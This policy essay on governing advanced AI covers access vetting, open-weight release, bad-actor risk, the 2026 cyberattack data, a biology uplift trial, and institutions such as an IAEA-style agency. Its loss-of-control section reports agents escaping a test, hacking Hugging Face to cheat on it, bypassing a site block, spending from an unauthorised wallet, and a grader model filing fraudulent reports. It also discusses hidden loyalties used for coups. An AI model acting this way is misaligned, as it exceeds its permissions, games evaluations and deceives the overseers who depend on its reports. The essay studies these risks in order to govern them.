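Company policies bind only the companies that adopt them. Today a hacker rejected by one company can apply to the next, while a hospital in Nairobi may have to convince each company separately. States could create common vetting by agreeing on what evidence customers must provide, letting companies share the names of people they have refused, and recognising each other's approvals. Officials could then judge a foreign customer by what it intends to do and how well it protects its account.

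Governments could also set a minimum standard for protecting model weights. A thief only has to break into the weakest laboratory that has a comparable model, so careful companies cannot fix this alone. But the governments best able to inspect a laboratory's security may also employ the most capable thieves, so a laboratory would have good reason to worry about showing its defences to foreign inspectors.

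Limits on open release would need state action most of all, because Moonshot's restraint did not bind DeepSeek. States could forbid companies from publishing the weights of models that test above a set level of ability, or require a delay. Under a six-month delay, for example, a company would give its model to vetted defenders in January and publish the weights in July. Testing would have to come before publication, because nobody can recall published weights. Testers would also have to estimate what the model could do after further training, and they would sometimes get this wrong. A delay is probably easier to agree on than a ban, because developers could still publish eventually.

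### Costs, and the case for openness

Restrictions take models away from people who would use them well. During the 18 days in June 2026, the customers who lost access to Mythos 5 included organisations that wanted to protect their own systems. People running an open-weight model on their own computers would have kept access. AISI also notes that users of open-weight models can keep their data private and adapt the models to their work, and that no provider can change or withdraw them. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires the weights.

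Price also affects who can use advanced AI. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are low enough for a small university in a poor country to test its own network, and for a criminal to attack it.

Poorer countries would probably lose the most. The Five Eyes ministers committed to timely access for their own countries, but most governments have no such promise. Many also lack the chips to run a large model themselves, though open weights at least let them choose whose computers to rent. Bello warns that these governments cannot see restricted models, which may also leave them unable to prepare for the dangers.

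Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that hardly anyone reviews, and that capabilities should spread gradually. The argument is serious because if each open release is only slightly better than what attackers already have, it adds little danger, and defenders can adapt step by step. If a model is restricted for a long time and then stolen, attackers could gain a large advance at once.

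The argument against restricting access is weaker for the first models that can break into well-defended systems, because defenders need time to use them before attackers can. Vetted access gives that time only to defenders who are approved, and a town's water company or a volunteer who maintains old free software probably isn't. A restriction should therefore last about as long as defenders need to make repairs, and the companies and governments that impose it should use that time to give many more defenders access. Otherwise, many defenders will still lack access when attackers eventually get an equally capable model from someone else.

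## How serious is the threat from bad actors?

If restricting advanced AI mostly gains time, the value of that time depends on what bad actors would do with the technology. A bad actor is a person, group or state that would deliberately use AI to cause serious harm. Thousands of thieves stealing customer records do limited damage, while one group that released an engineered virus could kill millions of people.

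### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed, some by extortionists or people seeking revenge and others by people who just wanted to see what would happen.

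He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". The threat of punishment does not stop them, so the police have to stop them before they act. With invented numbers, imagine that a million people have access to some weapon and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. They will make one attempt a year on average, and the chance of a whole decade without any is about 1 in 22,000. If every attempt succeeds unless the police prevent it, the police need to be this good:

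| People with access | Attempts a year | Share the police must stop to allow one success a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | None |
| 1 million | 1 | 99% |
| 100 million | 100 | 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 99.999% |

AI could move a weapon down this table by teaching more people how to make it, even if nobody became more malicious.

Making people less malicious would help surprisingly little. Suppose devastating civilisation could take anywhere from one attacker to a million, and we consider each factor of ten in that range equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. That interval covers about 5% of the range on a logarithmic scale. Bostrom gives a similar figure of a 5% to 10% reduction in risk.

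Bostrom therefore thinks that a world with such a technology would need extremely effective "preventive policing". In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. An attacker could work wherever the police were weakest, so the system would have to cover nearly every country. That makes his argument a case for global governance, not only for better policing at home. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system because he thinks people already know them well.

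The argument is valid, but it depends on how destructive the weapon is and how easy it is to make and use. If only one attempt in a hundred would succeed because most attackers are incompetent, a million people with access would produce one success a century, even without any policing. Bostrom also compares two weapons that each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a crude nuclear bomb, but a germ that could kill billions after a single release would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

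Bostrom considers it an open question whether any such technology exists, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. AI's effect on attackers' abilities so far is easiest to see in hacking.

### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

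In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used software that developers had designed to direct AI agents through authorised test attacks. They ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

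The NCSC did not find the agents exploiting any new kinds of weakness. They were faster and cheaper than human attackers, and they searched more thoroughly. An agent may take minutes to find a password or key that people had overlooked for years. The agency judged that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The agents are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier.

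Japan has published more detailed numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal information to a national commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in early October. These figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

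The Japanese figures do not show how much of this increase AI caused. Nippon.com writes only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI. Also, one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. The NCSC linked the attacks it saw to AI but gave no count. Since the two sources agree and cover the same months, AI probably explains a good part of the rise.

The evidence also arrived late. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, reported that on 3 November experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the number of software flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. The Japanese count ended before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so it does not reflect what attackers can do with that model.

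The NCSC's reassurance about good practice may not last either. On 1 December, a week after giving it, the agency told organisations to reassess their risk. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contains no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The agency now advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours, which many will find very difficult.

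Still, these attacks fall far short of Bostrom's scenario. Of the 830 Japanese incidents, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each. Hacking already has very many attackers, and society survives because a typical attack does little damage. Criminals who want a ransom also have a reason to limit the damage, since their victims must still be able to pay. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their goals fundamentally.

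### A biology trial with novices

Biology is closer to what worries Bostrom, because one success could be catastrophic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence, and were given goals but no instructions.

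The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks:

| Group | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and AI | 4 of 77 | 5.2% |
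| Internet alone | 5 of 76 | 6.6% |

The difference is far too small to support a conclusion. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69%, against 55% of the other group), and the AI group tended to get further through each procedure. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is good evidence against an enormous effect from AI in 2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

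The models are also old. Participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. A real attacker would have to obtain the supplies and complete the whole project without being caught.

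AI companies also assess the weapons risk of their own models. These assessments cover newer systems than the trial did, but less of the evidence is public. In April, Anthropic judged that its new model met the wording of its weapons threshold but did not pose the risk that the threshold was meant to identify. That judgement is consistent with the trial, because a model may give excellent written advice that a beginner cannot carry out. Hong and colleagues found such a gap between models' scores on biology tests and their usefulness in a laboratory. Only a new trial could show whether the gap is still as wide, and a company that wants to release a model has little reason to wait for one.

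### What this says about AGI

Once AI has been found to help attackers, that finding remains true unless defences improve, so the cyber evidence gives a rough minimum for what attackers could do with AGI. The biology trial is rather weak evidence about the maximum, because a finding that AI does not help attackers goes out of date when a better model appears.

The trial is more useful for showing why people failed. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, and the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and materials. Choosing DNA is intellectual work, so a system that matched human experts would by definition make far fewer of these mistakes. Other difficulties were physical, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they were healthy. AGI could explain these skills better, but a person would still need practice unless they could hire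 someone else or use an automated laboratory.

AGI might also help people who already have some training more than it helps novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a model's errors and ask it better questions. There are far fewer experts, so they would make fewer attempts, but more of those attempts might succeed. At the invented rate of one attempt per million people a year, 100,000 trained people would make one attempt every ten years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its efforts to make biological weapons failed. An evaluation that tests only novices would not show whether AI could supply what such a group lacked.

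### Attack and defence with the same AI

Defenders would have AGI too, so the danger depends partly on who gains more from it. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks attackers gain more from AI for now (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's AI can easily tell whether it has succeeded, because the break-in either works or fails, and the attacker loses little if it fails. A defender's AI often has no such test of success. It also works on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack, so a person has to approve each important step.

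Thoroughness helps attackers as well. Suppose a company has 100 possible ways in and has secured 99 of them. A human burglar who has time to try ten at random has a 10% chance of finding the open one, while an agent that tries all 100 will find it. A company that was fairly safe from people may therefore be unsafe from agents, even with the same defences.

But software makers can search their own code just as thoroughly before they release it, and a repair protects every customer who installs it. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Large technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin. If software contains a limited number of serious flaws, defenders could eventually remove most of them, and attackers'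 advantage would shrink. Old equipment that nobody updates would stay vulnerable for much longer.

Defence is slower in biology. AI may design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people, while an attacker needs to release a pathogen only once. Early detection, better ventilation and stocks of protective masks would all help, against natural epidemics as well as attacks. Even so, defenders probably could not respond to a new pathogen as fast as a software company can send out a patch.

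The best place to stop a biological attack may therefore be at the physical steps that AI cannot perform for the attacker. Bostrom suggests background checks for people who work in some laboratories. He also suggests having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures would still work after a capable open-weight model had made the knowledge available to everyone. They need international agreement, because a customer refused in one country could otherwise order from another, but states could adopt them without agreeing on what AGI is or who may use it.

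## Which problems could be larger than bad actors?

Many people who worry about AGI think most of the danger would remain even if access restrictions kept every criminal, terrorist and foreign spy from reaching an advanced model. The laboratories, and the governments and companies they approved, would still have the models.

RAND, an American research organisation that has long advised the US military, divides the danger into five "hard national security problems". Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a Senate subcommittee, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd:

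- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back.
- Systemic shifts: AGI might change what makes a state powerful, to the benefit of those that adopt it best.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might teach amateurs to make dangerous weapons.
- Artificial entities: AGI might act independently, beyond human control.
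- Instability: the race to build AGI might itself lead to war.

Restrictions aimed at bad actors mainly address the empowered nonexperts. That doesn't prove the other problems are larger, since Mitre gives no probabilities and one problem can easily outweigh the rest. The list also reflects its audience of senators who oversee the armed forces and want to know what threatens the United States, so it barely covers what a government could do to its own citizens with AGI, or what would happen to people whose work was no longer needed.

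### Loss of control

As agents become more capable, they can find more ways to earn their training rewards without doing what their developers intended, including ways the developers never thought of. Mitre adds that, in the extreme, an AGI might resist being turned off because it could not achieve its objective afterwards.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible, and some tried riskier and riskier methods instead.

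OpenAI also found that attempts at elaborate cheating became more common during an earlier training run, and that training then reinforced them. Bengio gives the same explanation in an essay, writing that if the scoring program does not notice the cheating, "it pays out anyway" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In June another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, which OpenAI did not discover until September. Both agents' written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical, but both went ahead. In the latest case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its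 findings. This is worrying because laboratories increasingly rely on AI to supervise AI.

Critics blame people for the breach of Hugging Face. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI neglected "very basic engineering practices" and found it convenient to credit the models with autonomy. The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) agrees, writing in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI's apology also advertised how powerful its models were. She quotes a security specialist who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

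OpenAI's account partly supports them. The company ran the tests with reduced safeguards. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what those messages meant. Better engineering would probably have prevented this particular breach.

But ordinary software does not break into another company when someone fails to contain it, and laboratories did not previously need such good containment for routine tests. One company's carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's agents also escaped from test environments that summer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

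The incidents are weaker evidence for a permanent loss of control. OpenAI staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, the same day their monitoring raised an alarm. The agents also got in each other's way. Most already had the answers they wanted, and kept attacking Hugging Face because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test. Although they disobeyed, they showed no lasting plan of their own. However, they were active inside Hugging Face for more than a week before OpenAI noticed, and a system that could copy itself to other computers in that time would be much harder to stop. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

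### AI that speeds up AI research

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and 19 others examine whether AI could compress years of progress into months. They describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems do research faster and more efficient ones let the same chips run more copies, giving a laboratory more research capacity to build still better systems. Once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's existing computers could do the work of at least millions of researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

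Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Economists summarise the balance in a number called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research staff. Each further doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one:

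| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | Progress fades |
| 1 | The same | Progress continues at a steady rate |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | Progress accelerates |

If r is 1.5 and one doubling takes five months, the next takes about four months and the one after that just over three. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed it, AI would be progressing ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

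Limited access to chips and slow training runs may well hinder an explosion. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and if experiments must grow along with the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion. A large training run can also take three months or more, however skilled the researchers are. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion.

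The best measurement of AI R&D acceleration so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

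METR guesses that AI's help explains about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

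A doubling is far from an explosion, and faster research could bring medical treatments forward by years. But it also leaves less time to prepare for every other problem in this section, and it may make people worse at supervising AI. A researcher who no longer writes code or designs experiments will eventually struggle to recognise flaws in either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a critical level of human understanding below which oversight is no longer meaningful.

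### Concentrated power

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A government that relied on AI to run its police, surveillance and weapons would need far fewer people to cooperate.

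In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone inside a laboratory could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the armed forces later adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, write that existing checks work only while "no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

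A president or chief executive who did this would be a bad actor, but vetting would not keep them out, because they would already have access and might even decide who else passed.

There has been no AI-enabled coup, so the evidence is indirect. A few companies have better models than the public can use, as Anthropic's chart of its unreleased models showed. But competitors are usually only months behind, and a plotter with a somewhat better model would still have to control barracks, ministries and streets. Armed forces may also be slow to give AI control of weapons. As long as several companies and governments have similar models, a coup by any one of them seems unlikely to succeed.

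That reassurance depends on the pace of progress. If AI research became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. An automated laboratory could therefore gain a decisive advantage even if its lead stayed at three months.

### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without a coup, a rebellious machine or any single great advance in AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and workers. If AI replaces more of these people each year, institutions will have less and less reason to serve them.

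Most people could lose all their bargaining power without anyone intending it, through decisions that may each be sensible. A company that replaces its accountants with AI saves money, and competitors that keep theirs may lose customers. A ministry that lets AI decide on benefits can clear its backlog. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this process that ends with people unable to earn enough to meet their basic needs.

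States that depend on oil revenue offer some evidence for the mechanism. Their rulers can pay for an army without taxing the public much, and many allow very little democracy. But Norway, which also earns a great deal from oil, had a working democracy before it found the oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Institutions that people build while they still have influence may therefore survive after the economic reason for them has weakened.

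*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. This seems to be a weakness, because millions of voters losing their jobs would probably demand laws against it and would have years to do so. The danger is greatest if each step is too small to provoke them.

An AGI threshold is badly suited to dealing with a gradual loss of human influence. If that influence declines by a few percent a year, no single event would prompt states to convene, and much of the decline could happen before AI matched people at most intellectual work.

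### War and sabotage

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to act first. Mitre stresses that beliefs could matter as much as the technology. A government that puts the chance of permanent domination by its rival at 2% might tolerate the risk, but at 20% it might attack a data centre. A rumour, or a company's boast to investors, could raise that estimate enough to prompt an attack, even if the rival's laboratory was nowhere near AGI.

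States have attacked unfinished projects before. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad before Iraq could start it up. Some historians think the attack made Iraq pursue nuclear weapons more seriously and in greater secrecy. Sabotaging an AI project could similarly drive the work into hidden or military laboratories. Some strategists nevertheless want to use the threat of sabotage as a standing deterrent.

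There are also reasons for calm. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and neither it nor the Soviet Union started a war over them. An AI project would be a less obvious danger than a bomb, because its military value depends on how the armed forces use it. Mitre himself says that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it first. If leaders believe this, they have less reason to panic about a competitor's breakthrough. But a cyber weapon that disabled an enemy's defences at once would be an exception, and leaders might not know whether they faced one.

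### What restricting access would change

Suppose governments require companies to keep the weights of advanced models private and let only vetted customers use them. This would affect the problems very differently:

| Problem | Effect of restricting access | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Reduces it for a time | Attackers have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model |
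| Loss of control | Mostly leaves it | Developers run the most capable agents themselves |
| Faster AI research | Leaves it | A laboratory can automate its research without any customers |
| Concentrated power | Worsens it | The few who have access gain an advantage over everyone else |
| Gradual loss of influence | Leaves it | Vetted companies can replace their workers too |
| War or sabotage | Could reduce or worsen it | Fewer groups can provoke a crisis, but an excluded state has more to fear |

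Restricting downloadable models would help somewhat with loss of control, because anyone who downloads a model can run agents without monitoring them. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those in the July incident. But the most capable agents will usually appear first inside a laboratory.

The most serious drawback of limiting access to AI is its effect on concentrated power. A government could use AI to search its opponents' messages and draft emergency laws. Newspapers, courts and opposition parties with a similar model could find hidden payments in the budget or prepare a legal challenge overnight. If they need the government's approval to use the model, they may never get it. Chan and colleagues therefore want citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI that can help them detect and contest unlawful acts. Mitre has also warned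 that progress on one of RAND's problems could worsen another, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025).

Publishing the weights would not fully solve this. A newspaper with 20 chips could run one copy of a very large model, while a government with a million chips could run tens of thousands. Publication would also give the model to terrorists. It may be better for companies to host the models and let almost anyone use them, while refusing the few requests that could help someone make a weapon. The newspaper would still depend on a company that could close its account, so it would need a right of appeal to a court. Wide access also would not reveal a loyalty hidden in the weights. Only auditors with access to the training process would have much chance of finding one.

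### Limits on the developers

Vetting customers would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was the user. Rules against loss of control have to cover what a developer does with its own models before anyone else can use them.

The two sides of the argument about that incident recommend fairly similar measures. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed a law requiring large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick rejects the idea that the models are about to go rogue, and thinks such a "kill switch" would address the wrong problem. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, and liability for harm to third parties. Chan and colleagues are far more worried about the models, but they also want reports on internal incidents, outside auditors and isolated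 environments for dangerous tests. A government could adopt most of these measures without deciding which side is right.

Chan and colleagues go further than Klonick by asking governments to consider limiting how much capabilities may grow within a given period. They also suggest preparing ways for data centres to pause particular automated research projects. Such limits are much harder to justify if the only problem is careless engineering. They could also be abused, since a government might slow every company except one it favoured.

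Governments would first need to know how much research AI is doing. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a total like this can hide a closed loop, meaning a line of research in which AI leads every step. If AI leads 26% of the tasks in each of a company's 100 projects, people are still involved in all of them. If it leads every task in 26 projects and none in the others, the total is the same, but those 26 projects run with hardly any human involvement. The paper therefore recommends that companies report each type of task separately and flag any closed loops.

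A company's own warning system is not enough. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed that threshold. An outside reviewer with access to internal data can at least raise such a disagreement, but most current rules don't require companies to let one in.

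### The case for starting with misuse

There is still a good case for dealing with bad actors first. Criminals already use AI, and so far they have done much more damage than disobedient agents. The autumn's rise in Japanese data breaches alone involved hundreds of incidents, while OpenAI's list has 19 entries, although AI did not cause all of the breaches. A government that neglected today's attacks to prepare for a coup or an intelligence explosion would struggle to justify that choice to victims, such as a hospital that had lost its records.

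Governments can also agree more easily on rules against misuse by outsiders. No government wants terrorists to have an engineered virus, and a rule against it requires little of the major powers. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, could vote for it without giving up any warheads. A limit on automated AI research would be a much larger sacrifice for the United States and China, because they would have to restrain their own laboratories.

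However, the order of events is less clear than this argument suggests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Britain's cyber agency dates the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. METR has already measured faster research. Work on a problem that arrives later may also need to start sooner, because it could take years to train auditors, write laws against the abuse of government AI and agree on inspections, and Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking.

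The first rules may also be hard to change. Klonick warns that any regulatory system is hard to replace, even once its faults are obvious. If states began by licensing three companies to serve vetted customers, those companies and their governments would have strong reasons to defend the arrangement later and to oppose rules that limited their own research. Shared incident reports and better protection for model weights would be a safer start, because they help against criminals now without requiring governments to decide who deserves to use AI.

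## What institutions would make up a unified regime?

A shared system for incident reports needs little more than a common form and people who read it. Limits on what laboratories may build need much more. A unified regime, meaning one set of binding international rules on advanced AI with a common body to apply them, would have to do at least six jobs:

- Set standards, which means saying which models the rules cover and which tests developers must run.
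- License development by giving or refusing permission for work above the limit, ideally before it starts.
- Inspect companies and governments to see whether they are doing what they promised.
- Respond to breaches, for example by ordering a developer to stop or cutting off its supply of chips.
- Share benefits, since countries that give up building the best models will expect something in return.
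- Settle disputes, as when a government thinks that inspectors have misread its records.

Existing international bodies rarely do all of this. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes safety standards and audits governments, but each country licenses its own pilots and airlines. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, but if a country breaks the rules, the agency can do little more than report it to the UN Security Council. The World Trade Organization settles disputes, but its appeals court stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked new judges.

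A body that set standards for AI would have some national rules to build on. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists frontier-risk frameworks from China and the United Arab Emirates, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and guidance from the EU and India. States would have to concede much more under a licensing system, because someone abroad might then influence what their own companies build. The main proposals differ most over who grants permission and whether the regime supervises models built by others or builds its own.

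### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would write safeguards against unsafe development of frontier AI, check that states complied with them, and promote research. It would also help poorer countries with skills and computing power, which would give them a reason to join.

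The agency would leave licensing to national regulators. At first, companies would only notify their government before a very large training run. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, much as the builder of a nuclear power plant does, and eventually the regulator might have to approve the run. The agency would write the common standards and check that governments were applying them, remotely at first and perhaps later by sending auditors into data centres.

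Belfield compares this with a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation, which would certify whole countries instead of monitoring individual companies and data centres. The proposal is based partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Certifying countries requires fewer inspectors and exposes fewer commercial secrets. But a government that wanted to hide a project could get certified more easily, since the certifiers would mostly be examining its laws.

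To give the agency some force, Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. Any country could qualify by changing its own laws, unlike under today's American export controls, which exclude countries by name. Belfield notes that chip supply is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear technology. Each of the nuclear-related goods on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The agreement would start with a registry that gave every advanced chip a unique number.

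Critics of the comparison with the IAEA say that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that testing models will supply the missing evidence. Critics also object that software, unlike uranium, is intangible, and he answers that inspectors can watch the training, which needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. Some critics think the IAEA has failed, but Belfield says most assessments find it remarkably successful, and 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it.

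The answer about equipment is less convincing now than when Belfield gave it. Belfield assumed that training compute would keep driving progress, and thought that by 2030 a single run might use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Yet most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than five times GPT-4's total. Belfield acknowledged that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for these institutions, and such improvements have made important training runs harder to detect. They have weakened the case for the chip agreement less, because a country without new chips might still manage to train one good model but would struggle to serve millions of users or run the experiments for the next one.

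The agency would also need national regulators to supervise, but the two most important, those of the United States and China, are missing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that in the United States "no single institution clearly owns model evaluation" or decisions on release. Several agencies are competing for the role. China has at least as many bodies with an interest in AI, and Asia Society finds that it also lacks an evaluator with clear authority over frontier risks. In both countries the people who know how to test models often have no power to act on the results. Without a clearly responsible regulator in each country, the international agency would struggle to check that the common standards were being applied.

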